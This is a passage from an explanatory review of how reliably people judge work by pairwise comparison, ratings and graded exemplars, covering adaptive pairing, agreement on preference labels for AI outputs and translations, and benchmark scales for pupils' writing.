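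In Gürel and colleagues' simulations, SSR did not exceed the true reliability on average. With about 30 comparisons per essay, SSR was 0.84 and the true reliability was 0.86. With about 52, both were 0.92. However, the simulated judges all followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. The team then tried the rule on 50 essays by English learners, with four of the researchers as raters. After 30 comparisons per essay, SSR was 0.89, and the results correlated at 0.71 and 0.73 with experts' rubric scores. According to Verhavert and colleagues, random pairs need a similar number of comparisons to reach that SSR. The rule seems to avoid inflating SSR, but there is little sign that it reduces the number of comparisons needed.

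Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, also have their adaptive algorithm sometimes pick a pair at random. They prove that the estimates then converge on the true values. The proof applies to very large numbers of comparisons, so it doesn't rule out inflated reliability in a short exercise. They also propose a reliability measure that compares the spread of the values with the uncertainty in them. In simulations it rose with the accuracy of the ranking, but it needs to be tested with real judges.

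Another solution is to compare new work only with exemplars whose values are already fixed, so a lucky win can't change the exemplar's value.

### How to check an adaptive scale

The best check is to repeat the exercise with different raters. Wang and Zheng (2025), in *Assessing intelligibility as conceptualised within the CEFR Companion Volume (CV) framework*, did this with RM Compare, a platform that uses the wider gap. Six experienced judges and six novices separately compared recordings of 30 Mandarin speakers repeating English sentences. Average SSR was 0.94 for the experienced group and 0.91 for the novices. The two groups' rankings correlated with each other at 0.87 to 0.93, depending on the sentence. Their correlations with rankings from a rubric were 0.82 to 0.90.

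These results are much better than those for the International Baccalaureate essays, but the recordings were an easy test for the algorithm. Each group made about 300 comparisons per sentence, and 30 recordings form only 435 pairs, so the algorithm soon had to include unequal pairs.

Splitting the raters of a single adaptive exercise into two halves is a weaker check, because the pairings in both halves depended on all the raters' choices. An essay that got lucky early with raters in one half will be paired with other lucky essays in the other half too, which can make the two sets of values agree more than they should.

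Even with random pairs, SSR needs a lot of data to be accurate. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022) recommends 41 comparisons per item, but notes that this number depends partly on the simulated sets.

### Adaptive pairs of AI outputs

The studies above used student work, recordings or simulated data. None compared adaptive with random pairing on AI outputs, so it remains untested whether adaptive pairing also inflates reliability when people judge AI outputs. The mathematics does suggest where to expect inflation.

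Adaptive pairing offers little benefit for answers to a single prompt. If their standard deviation is 0.5 logits, as in the earlier example, random pairs already provide 90% of the maximum information. An algorithm that selects close pairs would mostly be responding to noise. Crompvoets and colleagues also warn that SSR may be too high whenever the true variance is below 1, and here it would be only 0.25.

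Public rankings of chatbots are different because each chatbot takes part in so many comparisons. The ranking mentioned earlier averaged about 26,000 per chatbot, which can reduce the standard error to about 0.01 logits. With that many comparisons, early luck has no lasting effect if the ranking keeps linking strong and weak chatbots. Early luck matters more for a newly added chatbot, because its standard error is still at least 0.45 logits after 20 comparisons, when an adaptive algorithm would already be choosing its opponents.

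More comparisons don't help if people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people prefer chatbot A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. The model predicts they prefer A to C 69% of the time. If the real figure is also 60%, an algorithm that rarely pairs A with C won't reveal the error, and further comparisons of neighbours will only make the wrong estimate of the distance between A and C look more precise. About 400 direct comparisons of A and C would be enough to expose the error.

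Choosing pairs adaptively can also stretch the scale of a reward model's scores. A developer can collect fewer labels by asking raters only about pairs that the current reward model scores almost equally. Each answer usually appears in just one comparison, so a chance win or loss can't affect its later opponents. But near-equal pairs provide little evidence about whether all the gaps between scores are too large. If the scores are twice as large as they should be and the developer keeps the same penalty for drifting from the starting model, the penalty has only half its intended effect.

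The usual accuracy test won't detect this, because doubling every score leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The developer has to check the predicted percentages instead, for example by testing whether raters choose the favoured answer 90% of the time when the reward model predicts 90%.

Adaptive pairing can also make raters look worse than they are. Suppose the odds that a rater picks the better output are 2 to 1 in every pair, as Pollitt's team intended. Two raters who choose independently will agree on only 56% of pairs, a kappa of 0.11, and even a perfect reward model would match only 67% of their labels. The same people might agree on 75% of random pairs. A developer who uses adaptive pairing should therefore keep some randomly chosen pairs, have at least two people label each one, and calculate rater agreement and model accuracy on those pairs alone.

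## Do raters of AI outputs agree more on preferences than on ratings?

Having two people label each pair shows how much raters agree on preferences, but not whether they would have agreed more on scores. Researchers have to collect both preferences and scores on the same outputs to compare the two. Most who did found that raters agreed slightly more on preferences, but the difference was smaller than many developers assume.

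### The early experiments

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. They asked for comparisons mainly because people found it "much easier" to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they reported no agreement figures for either format. They also tested training on scores against training on comparisons. A computer supplied both kinds of label, so the test did not measure human consistency.

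Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much raters agreed on ratings and on preferences. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two machine translations into English. Sixteen students scored the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen students saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or marked "no preference". Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.23 for the scores and 0.24 for the preferences. Standardising each student's scores raised the alpha for scores to 0.28.

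The students also judged a quarter of the material twice. They were more consistent when choosing (average alpha 0.51) than when scoring (0.40), but with so few students the difference could easily be due to chance.

Kreutzer and colleagues then cleaned the data in two ways, and which format had higher agreement depended on the method. When they kept only the most self-consistent students, alpha rose to 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for preferences. When they dropped the most disputed items, it rose to 0.32 for scores and 0.35 for preferences. A later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), cites the 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that people score more reliably than they choose. Those two figures come from 8 of the 16 people who gave scores and 5 of the 14 who gave preferences.

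Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked whether the two formats favour the same answers. Thirteen crowdworkers scored 1,000 chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the same answers in 500 pairs. Four people judged every item. Bansal and colleagues turned the scores into choices, counting equal scores as a tie, and found that the two formats gave different results for about 60% of pairs. Their full results make this look less serious:

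| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the conflicts between ratings and preferences involve a tie in only one of the two formats. The formats agreed with each other about as much as individual raters did. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth rater's choices with the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found an agreement score of 62.7%. Comparing the two formats by the same rule gives 63.1%. Random labels with the same mix of wins and ties would score about 56%. So these raters agreed on which answer was better only slightly more than chance, and changing the format made little visible difference.

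Some of the disagreement came from the answers being rated. They were all generated by one small model, and about 80% scored above the midpoint of the scale. Scores were also closer in pairs where the formats produced opposite winners than in pairs where they produced the same winner.

Bansal and colleagues think raters look for different things when they compare answers than when they score them. In one of their examples, the people comparing two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while the people scoring them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. The format may well have this effect, but different people did the two tasks, so the difference could equally come from their tastes.

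### Seeing two outputs at once

Later researchers had the same raters use both formats. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. First, they saw one translation at a time and marked its errors, from which the researchers calculated a score. Second, they marked errors in two translations shown side by side. Third, they saw two translations and only said which was better, with options for "much better" and "about the same". The researchers reduced every result to a win, a loss or a tie before calculating alpha, so the three formats are directly comparable:

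| | Marking errors, one at a time | Marking errors, side by side | Preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Plain preferences beat marking one text at a time by only 0.02 and 0.006. The largest gain came when translators marked errors with both texts side by side but still scored each one. This suggests that seeing the outputs together matters more than choosing between them.

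Song and colleagues found a likely reason. When two translations contained the same error, translators working on one text at a time often marked it in only one of them or gave it different severities. For Chinese to English, they marked shared errors identically 24% of the time, compared with 67% when they saw the two translations side by side. Marking a shared error in only one translation creates a false difference in score, which would also explain why one-at-a-time marking produced so few ties.

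Consistency also improved, from 24% to 45%, for translations that the raters had not seen side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing texts sharpened the raters' standards. But the one-at-a-time labels date from 2023 and the others from 2024, so practice may explain the improvement instead. The researchers also concede that the gains in agreement were not statistically significant. They had deliberately chosen translation systems of similar quality, which makes agreement difficult in any format.

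The same system came out ahead under all three formats in nine of the ten pairs, and the remaining pair was too close to call. Asking only for a preference cost about a third less than marking errors, so it was the best value for ranking the systems.

### Both formats on chatbot answers

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project is closer to what most developers do. Raters scored two answers to the same prompt for helpfulness and other qualities on a five-point scale. Then they said which answer they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Before any filtering, agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.465 for helpfulness scores (*HelpSteer2*, 2024) and 0.489 for preferences (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024).

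The ratings and preferences weren't independent. A rater who had just given the answers a 4 and a 2 would be unlikely to prefer the second, and the gap in helpfulness scores correlated with the preference at 0.90. So the near-equal kappas can't show how well raters would have agreed if they had chosen without scoring first.

When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A five-level helpfulness scale has too few levels to separate all the answers that people can tell apart when they see them together.

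Published agreement figures are usually much higher than these, because developers filter the labels first:

| | Before filtering | After some filtering | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Preferences | 0.489 | 0.843 | 0.878 |

Three to five people labelled their preference for each pair. The team kept the three most similar labels and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. It then dropped another 22% of pairs, whose labels averaged out to no preference.

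Keeping the most similar labels raises agreement even if raters are guessing. Suppose five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers. At least three of them must choose the same answer, so keeping the three most similar labels gives perfect agreement on every pair of answers. The effect is weaker with six options and with fewer than five raters.

Wang and colleagues used the same kind of filter for the larger successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, so its weighted kappa of 0.89 (0.86 for multilingual prompts and about 0.90 for the rest) measures agreement only on the labels kept after filtering. The filter may well produce better training data, but the unfiltered 0.489 from the earlier dataset is a better guide to how closely one more rater would agree with the rest.

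### Experts judging paintings

The most thorough comparison of ratings and preferences is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, which introduced the PPAINT dataset in May 2026. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with five specialists and 50 paintings for each of three genres. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared the same paintings in pairs on those five qualities, with ties allowed. They covered 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each genre, making 45,900 pairwise judgments.

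The researchers turned each expert's choices into a ranking with Elo, a method from chess that raises an item's value after a win and lowers it after a loss. They then measured how well the five rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings, and preferences were ahead in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality. Five random rankings would have an average W of 0.2, not 0, so it helps to convert W into the average correlation between two raters' rankings:

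$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

With $m = 5$ raters, this gives about 0.74 for preferences and 0.62 for ratings.

That comparison favours preferences, because each expert scored a painting once on each quality but saw it in about 24 comparisons. The researchers therefore ran a control that compares single judgments. As Benton and Gallacher did with essay marks, they turned each expert's scores into artificial choices on the same 612 pairs, here counting equal scores as ties, and compared these with the real choices:

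| Agreement on the same pairs | Real preferences | Choices made from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa (kappa for several raters) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| All five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| At least four agree | 65.6% | 52.7% |

The advantage remains, so extra judgments can't explain all of it. The coarse scale may explain some of the rest. When an expert gives 50 paintings one of five scores, at least 18% of the possible pairs must tie, even if the expert can tell the paintings in each pair apart. A ten-point scale might have narrowed the gap.

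Another control varied the number of experts. A ranking from one expert's preferences correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five, compared with 0.79 for one expert's ratings. With three experts, the figures were 0.95 and 0.91. This control equalises the number of people but not the amount of work, since each expert made 612 choices per quality, compared with 50 scores.

The experts spent about 7 hours in total on rating and about 108 on comparing. For comparisons, the average correlation between individual experts was 0.74, which gives a panel of five a reliability of 0.93 by the Spearman-Brown formula. For ratings, the correlation was 0.62, so reaching the same reliability would take about nine experts per genre and about 13 hours in all. The preferences were more consistent per judgment, but hiring more people to give ratings would probably have achieved the same consistency in an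 eighth of the time.

The experts always rated the paintings before comparing them, so familiarity with the paintings may have increased their agreement on preferences. But while rating, they had reference paintings for the score levels in a side panel, which should have increased their agreement on ratings. Both formats also had detailed written criteria. Without the reference paintings and criteria, the experts might have agreed less on the ratings.

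The larger limitation is that the experts judged paintings. The researchers chose good, medium and poor examples for each genre, so many pairs were probably easy. Two answers from the same chatbot can be much closer in quality. They may also contain factual errors that a rater can't spot without checking. The experts could compare any two paintings in a genre, whereas most preference datasets compare only answers to the same prompt.

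### Combining the two formats

The researchers in the painting study also combined the two kinds of label. They used preferences to order the paintings and a few ratings to set the zero and the unit of the scale.

For each genre and quality, they looked for two paintings near each of the scores 2, 3 and 4 on which the experts' ratings differed least. These paintings became anchors. The program then ran through all the preferences 150 times, updating the Elo values. After each run, it moved every anchor 15% of the way back towards a target value, with the targets for neighbouring scores 400 points apart. Finally, it converted each painting's value $q_i$ into a score between 1 and 5:

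$$\hat{s}_i = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq_i + b)}}$$

The program fitted $a$ and $b$ to the anchors. If the anchors exactly match their targets, a painting 200 points above the middle anchors gets about 3.5 and one 800 points above them gets 4.6. The curve flattens towards the ends, so no painting can score below 1 or above 5.

To check the result, the researchers repeated the process with a version of Bradley-Terry that allows for ties. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points and implied the same result for 98.5% of pairs. Without anchors, the average difference was 0.28 points. The scores therefore don't depend much on the formula. But both methods used the same preferences and anchors, so their agreement isn't evidence that the anchors were in the right place.

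The researchers chose the paintings with the least disagreement among five raters as anchors, which may also help less than it seems. If rating errors are normally distributed and equally large for every painting, how much the five raters differ is unrelated to how accurate their average is. Choosing paintings this way improves the anchors only if some paintings are easier to rate than others, which is plausible. Asking more experts to rate the anchors would be a more reliable way to fix the scale.

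### Would the same person choose the same answer again?

Raters can disagree because their tastes differ or because they choose carelessly. Asking the same rater to repeat a judgment a few days later helps to separate the two, because a person's taste should change little in that time.

In the October 2026 study *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. Random answers would match an earlier preference only 41% of the time, rather than 50%, if 18% of them were "about the same", as in the full dataset.

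Even so, 68% implies a lot of noise in each label. Ignoring ties, suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time. They then make the same choice twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 68% when $p$ is 80%. One label in five would go against the person's own usual preference. The table applies the same calculation to each strength of preference:

| First answer | Same choice after three days | Implied chance of picking the usual favourite |
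|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 80% |

The pairs weren't especially close, either. The researchers had selected those where knowing about the user made the greatest difference to the answer.

The painting experts were more consistent. Each judged 30 pairs twice and gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the expert. But they saw the repeats during the same phase of the work, sometimes only ten pairs later, so they may have remembered their first answer. Their expertise or the wider range of quality could also explain the better result.

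### Ties and strength of preference

If raters can't declare a tie, they have to pick a winner even when they see no difference, and their guesses show up as disagreement. HelpSteer2-Preference deliberately left out a tie option so that raters would look for small differences instead of staying neutral. As a result, the labels for 22% of pairs averaged out to zero.

When ties are allowed, raters disagree about how close two outputs must be to count as equal. One painting expert never declared a tie, while another declared one in a quarter of pairs. Experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group.

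The version of Bradley-Terry used in the painting study, which the statistician Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, treats a tie as evidence that two items are close:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(u_A+u_B)/2}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B} + \nu\, e^{(u_A+u_B)/2}}$$

$\nu$ describes how readily people declare a tie. If $\nu$ is 1, equally good items tie 33% of the time, items 2 logits apart 24%, and items 4 logits apart 12%. Among the pairs that don't tie, the odds of winning are the same as in the ordinary model. But a single $\nu$ for everybody poorly describes a panel in which raters' tie rates range from 0% to 26%.

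A tie also doesn't show whether both outputs are good or both are bad. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), raters comparing two lines of reasoning could choose "both are equally good" or "both are equally bad", which recovers a little of the absolute information that preferences lose. The three raters called 41% to 53% of the 100 pairs a tie of either kind and still agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. So raters can agree well even when ties are frequent, at least when they are judging something as definite as whether the reasoning holds up.

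Asking raters how much better one answer is creates a problem similar to severity, because they can differ in what they call "much better". In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one company judged general, science and coding prompts and often expressed strong preferences, while raters from another judged multilingual prompts and more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their raters differently, but note that the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the answers differed less. A developer who combines labels from both companies can't assume that "much better" means the same in each.

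### Why the results differ

In the studies that collected both formats, the gap in agreement on single judgments was small:

| Study | Measure | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Alpha | 0.23 (0.28 standardised) | 0.24 |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | Weighted kappa | 0.465 | 0.489 |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English | Alpha, after conversion to choices | 0.218 | 0.238 |
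| Song and colleagues, English to German | Alpha, after conversion to choices | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Fleiss' kappa, after conversion to choices | 0.306 | 0.373 |

Only the last three rows measure agreement the same way for both formats. In the first two, the researchers calculated agreement on scores for one format and on preferences for the other. By the formula given earlier, two raters whose scores correlate at 0.28 would choose the same translation from a random pair 59% of the time, a kappa of 0.18. So the preference alpha of 0.24 in Kreutzer and colleagues' study may show more agreement than the standardised 0.28 for ratings, though this isn't certain because they had picked pairs that differed more than random ones.

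Ratings also get credit for something that preferences can't measure. Some prompts get better answers than others, and raters who notice this will agree more on their scores. A preference between two answers to the same prompt can't reflect it. Suppose that the variance in quality is 1, half of it between prompts and half between answers to the same prompt, and that severity has a variance of 0.25 and noise 0.75. The reliability of single scores is then

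$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.25 + 0.75} = 0.50$$

If the same raters report the difference between two answers to one prompt, severity cancels, but so does the variance between prompts:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.75} = 0.40$$

Preferences look less reliable here, although the raters are equally noisy in both formats. The fair method is to convert the scores into choices on the same pairs, as in the last three rows.

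Even that method's results depend on how fine the scoring scale is. Bansal and colleagues' seven-point ratings tied in 41% of pairs, compared with 31% for direct choices. In Song and colleagues' study, scores calculated from marked errors tied in only 7%, far fewer than direct choices did. Agreement on ratings can fall when the scale is so coarse that real differences become ties, or so fine that noise decides the winner. Part of the apparent advantage of preferences may therefore come from the choice of scale.

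How close the outputs are can affect agreement far more than the format does, as the adaptive pairing example showed. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of replies written for dementia care. They agreed most on the easier comparisons, with a kappa of 0.78 for the new model against a standard one.

The question raters are asked matters as much. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed on only 56% of pairs, an alpha of 0.12. Agreement was 58% both for pairs with a large gap in quality and for pairs with a small one, but a language model had estimated those gaps, and its estimates may not match what people find persuasive. The alpha of 0.12 for persuasiveness and the kappa of 0.71 for reasoning both come from preferences, yet they differ far more than any two formats in the table.

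Song and colleagues' translators and the painting experts were all professionals, but only the painting experts agreed noticeably more on preferences than on ratings, so expertise doesn't explain the difference. The translators had a list of error types to apply, while the painting experts had to put a number on qualities such as artistic conception. The painting experts' gain from preferences was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour. This fits the idea that comparing helps most when people have little sense of what number to give, as with the city distances in Shah and colleagues' experiments. Many developers ask raters to judge overall helpfulness, which is also vague, so they might see a larger gain than Song and colleagues did.

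Some developers choose preferences for the practical reason that they can't hold raters to a shared standard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives this reason for its human and AI raters, while acknowledging evidence that scoring answers one at a time can work better. The painting experts had reference works in view to give them a shared standard, and their average scores still differed by more than a point on a five-point scale.

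## Do graded exemplars make scores more consistent?

The painting experts' reference works formed a simple benchmark scale, a graded series of exemplars that raters compare with new work. But every expert had them, so we can't tell from that study whether they helped. Education researchers have tested this on pupils' writing by having some raters use exemplars and others score the same texts without them. The exemplars made raters much more alike in how severely they scored, but had little effect on how well they agreed about which texts were better.

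### The first benchmark scales

Benchmark scales are older than Thurstone's law. In 1910 Edward Thorndike, a psychologist at Columbia University's Teachers College, published one for children's handwriting. Between 23 and 55 judges sorted the samples into groups they considered equally spaced in merit, and Thorndike took the average or median of their judgments. Milo Hillegas, also at Columbia, published a scale for English composition in 1912. *Large-Scale Writing Assessment Practices and the Influence of Objectivity*, a history of writing tests, reports that Hillegas started with 7,000 compositions. He added pieces by adults at the top and bottom of the scale because he couldn't find pupils' work that was good or bad enough.

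Hillegas turned percentages into distances much as Thurstone later did. His unit was a difference in merit that 75% of judges recognise. If $x_{12}$ is again the share of judges who prefer sample 1, converted into standard deviations, the distance is

$$\frac{x_{12}}{0.674}$$

because 0.674 is the value of $x_{12}$ for 75%. Thorndike, in *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale*, gives an example in which 76.6% of 160 English teachers preferred one composition to another, which puts the two 1.08 units apart. As on Thurstone's scales, the unit depends on the judges. These teachers worked quickly and put two of the scale's samples 2.5 units apart, while more careful judges had put them 3.0 apart.

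The scale also had a zero, a sample that judges thought had no merit. Hillegas defined merit only as "just that quality which competent persons commonly consider as merit", so his scale could show how expert readers ranked a text, but not whether they were right.

To use the scale, a teacher found the sample closest in merit to a new composition and gave the composition that sample's value. A teacher who grades without a scale may have an odd idea of what each mark means, and may also misjudge how the composition compares with that idea. Thorndike thought a shared scale would remove the first error by replacing the teacher's personal standard, but teachers could still make mistakes in the comparison.

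Thorndike expected those mistakes to be large. One judge in four fails to see a difference of one unit, so a composition worth 5.7 might get less than 4.7 from a quarter of judges and more than 6.7 from another quarter. He thought seeing the whole scale would help, since a judge who misplaces a composition against one sample can notice the mistake when comparing the composition with the others.

*Supplementing the Hillegas Scale* (Trabue, 1917) reports a result that fits this. Trabue had 139 judges rank 30 compositions and then score them on the Hillegas scale. For a composition with a median score of 8.0, Thorndike's calculation predicts that a quarter of the judges would give 7.0 or less and another quarter 9.0 or more. Only about 10% scored it that low and about 10% that high, which implies roughly half the expected spread. But this was one composition, and Trabue found the result surprising,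 so judges may have disagreed more about the others.

Trabue also describes teachers' complaints about the samples. The lowest three were artificial, some were too short to judge, and teachers found it hard to compare a sentence about a Shakespeare character with a description of Ichabod Crane. The gaps between samples were uneven, and while one was 1.83 units, another was 0.66. Trabue built a supplement, mostly from pupils' own work, whose first seven samples were all about what the writer would like to do next Saturday.

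According to the history of writing tests, research on scoring whole compositions had almost stopped by 1930. Standardised tests of separate skills were quicker and gave more consistent results.

### Calibrating exemplars with pairwise comparisons

Sandy Heldsinger and Stephen Humphry of the University of Western Australia have developed a modern, two-stage version. In the first stage, teachers compare many texts in pairs to produce a scale, and the researchers pick exemplars from it. In the second, other teachers score new texts by placing them among the exemplars. Teachers therefore have to do the slow comparative judgment (CJ) only once.

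Humphry and Heldsinger (2020), in *A Two-Stage Method for Obtaining Reliable Teacher Assessments of Writing*, applied this to 160 stories by children aged 5 to 12. In the first stage, 23 teachers made 3,532 comparisons of random pairs, so each story appeared about 44 times. The resulting scale had a reliability of 0.96 on an index similar to scale separation reliability (SSR). The researchers chose 17 stories spaced equally along the scale and described the typical features at each level.

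In the second stage, 12 teachers who had not seen the stories before scored 25 others from the same collection. The screen showed the new story beside the exemplars, and the teacher decided whether it matched one of them or fell between two. The average correlation between two teachers' scores was 0.84. It was 0.86 in a second group of 37 people, mostly teachers working towards a certificate in the method. Once they knew the exemplars, people took about 7.4 minutes per story.

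Teachers differed little in how strictly they scored. Their average scores had a standard deviation of 16 points in the first group and 14 in the second, compared with 64 for the differences between stories. The variance from strictness was therefore only about 5% or 6% of the variance in story quality. The strictest teachers still scored about 31 points below the rest, or one and a half times the gap between neighboring exemplars.

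These figures are less impressive than they look because the stories varied so widely, from a five-year-old's first attempts to a twelve-year-old's four pages. If the stories had varied half as much in quality and the teachers' errors had stayed the same size, the correlation would have been about 0.56 instead of 0.84, and severity variance would have been about a quarter of the variance in quality. No group scored the stories without exemplars, and Humphry and Heldsinger did not report how closely the scores matched the stories' positions from the first stage, which would have tested whether the exemplars kept raters on the original scale.

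Humphry's *A two stage assessment method for assessing oral language in early childhood* applies the method to speech instead of writing, using stories that children aged about four to nine tell aloud.

### Scoring the same letters with and without exemplars

A Dutch experiment includes the missing comparison group. In *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023) had 36 undergraduates score letters by 34 primary school pupils. Each pupil had written two letters to fictional companies, one about a sweets promotion and one about collecting toy Smurfs, and each rater scored the letters on one of these topics.

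The researchers randomly assigned the raters, none of whom had any training, to one of three methods. Eleven gave each letter an overall score from 1 to 10, with five criteria in mind. Thirteen used a checklist of 15 features, such as whether the letter had a formal greeting. Twelve used a benchmark scale of five letters with scores of 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130, each with an explanation of its level.

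Bouwer and colleagues then divided the variance in the scores by source:

| Source of variance | Overall score | Benchmark scale | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' general writing ability | 23% | 33% | 28% |
| Pupils doing better in one letter than the other | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| Difference between the two tasks | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Severity of raters | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| Other disagreement and random error | 26% | 35% | 37% |

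Severity accounted for much less of the variance with exemplars. With groups this small, neither 35% nor 8% is precise, but a rough variance-ratio test suggests that so large a gap is unlikely to be chance. Yet the reliability of a single rater hardly changed on average:

| | Overall score | Benchmark scale | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets letter | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Smurf letter | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

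Exemplars went with higher reliability for the sweets letter and lower reliability for the Smurf letter, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The two results fit together because this reliability measure, like some forms of the intraclass correlation, ignores severity. The first table shows how much this matters. The real differences between letters on one task come from its first two rows, so for overall scores the reliability of one rater is

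$$\frac{0.23 + 0.10}{0.23 + 0.10 + 0.26} = 0.56$$

Adding severity to the bottom of the fraction gives the reliability that applies when different raters score different letters:

| Reliability of one rater | Overall score | Benchmark scale | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity ignored | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Severity counted as error | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

As Thorndike expected, exemplars gave raters a shared standard but didn't make them much better at comparing a letter with it. The residual share rose from 26% to 35% mainly because shares have to add up to 100%. The residual fell slightly relative to the real differences between letters.

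The gain from 0.35 to 0.54 is large for a developer who has each rater score a different batch of outputs and uses the raw scores. Exemplars add little if every rater scores the same outputs, or if the developer can subtract each rater's average. They also can't improve pairwise preferences by removing severity, because a rater's severity affects both outputs equally and already cancels out.

The raters had become similar to each other in severity, but as a group they were still stricter than the people who set the scale. The pupils' letters came from the same project as the exemplars, so their average score should have been close to 100. The raters' averages were 91 for the sweets letter and 83 for the Smurf letter, too far below 100 for chance to explain with 34 letters.

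A checklist reduced severity just as much, but its scores depended more on the task. Exemplars also changed the meaning of the scores less than the checklist did. After correction for random error, scores given with exemplars correlated with overall scores at 1.00 and 0.96 on the two letters, while checklist scores correlated with overall scores at 0.97 and 0.86. Bouwer and colleagues estimate that a school would need four texts and two raters with exemplars, or at least three raters with either of the other methods, to measure a pupil's general writing ability with a reliability of 0.70.

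### Exemplars against comparative judgment

Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, compared a benchmark scale directly with CJ. They used 183 texts in which Belgian pupils explained to an alien what a school is. Fourteen students with no experience of either method judged them:

| | Benchmark scale | CJ, trained | CJ, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
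| Raters | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Judgments of each text | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Total rating time | about 8 hours | about 24 hours | about 24 hours |
| Reliability | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with benchmark scores | | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Even a single rater using the benchmarks reached a reliability of 0.84, after about four hours' work. On these figures, scoring with exemplars was at least as reliable as comparative judgment and took a sixth of the time.

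The benchmark reliability figure is an intraclass correlation, while the CJ figures are SSR. This probably makes CJ look better in the comparison, because an SSR of 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.73 with a new panel, by the earlier calculation. But Bouwer and colleagues standardised each benchmark rater's scores first, which removes any difference in severity. The 0.91 therefore doesn't show whether the two raters used the numbers in the same way, although that is what exemplars improved most in the 2023 experiment.

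Two raters are also very few. In Humphry and Heldsinger's first group, the correlation between two teachers ranged from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the pair, so another two students might have done much worse. The two benchmark raters had trained together as well, and could have picked up the same peculiar standard. But in that case their scores would have matched other people's judgments poorly. Random error limits the correlation between two sets of scores to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the benchmark scores and the trained CJ group, the limit is

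$$\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.82} = 0.86$$

The actual correlation was 0.87, as high as it could be. The trained CJ raters had practised on the benchmark texts, which may have given both groups the same standard. But the untrained raters had not, and their correlation of 0.81 was still close to its limit of 0.85. These two raters were reliable, but it is unclear how typical they were. It is also unclear how much the exemplars contributed to their reliability, because nobody scored the texts without exemplars.

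Benchmark scores also bunched near the middle of the scale. The five exemplars were among the texts that the CJ raters compared, so their positions under the two methods can be set side by side. Bouwer and colleagues converted the CJ values to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

| Exemplar's set score | CJ score | Texts below it, benchmark raters | Texts below it, CJ |
|---|---|---|---|
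| 70 | 74 | 5% | 5% |
| 85 | 94 | 14% | 33% |
| 100 | 98 | 40% | 43% |
| 115 | 111 | 90% | 76% |
| 130 | 121 | 100% | 93% |

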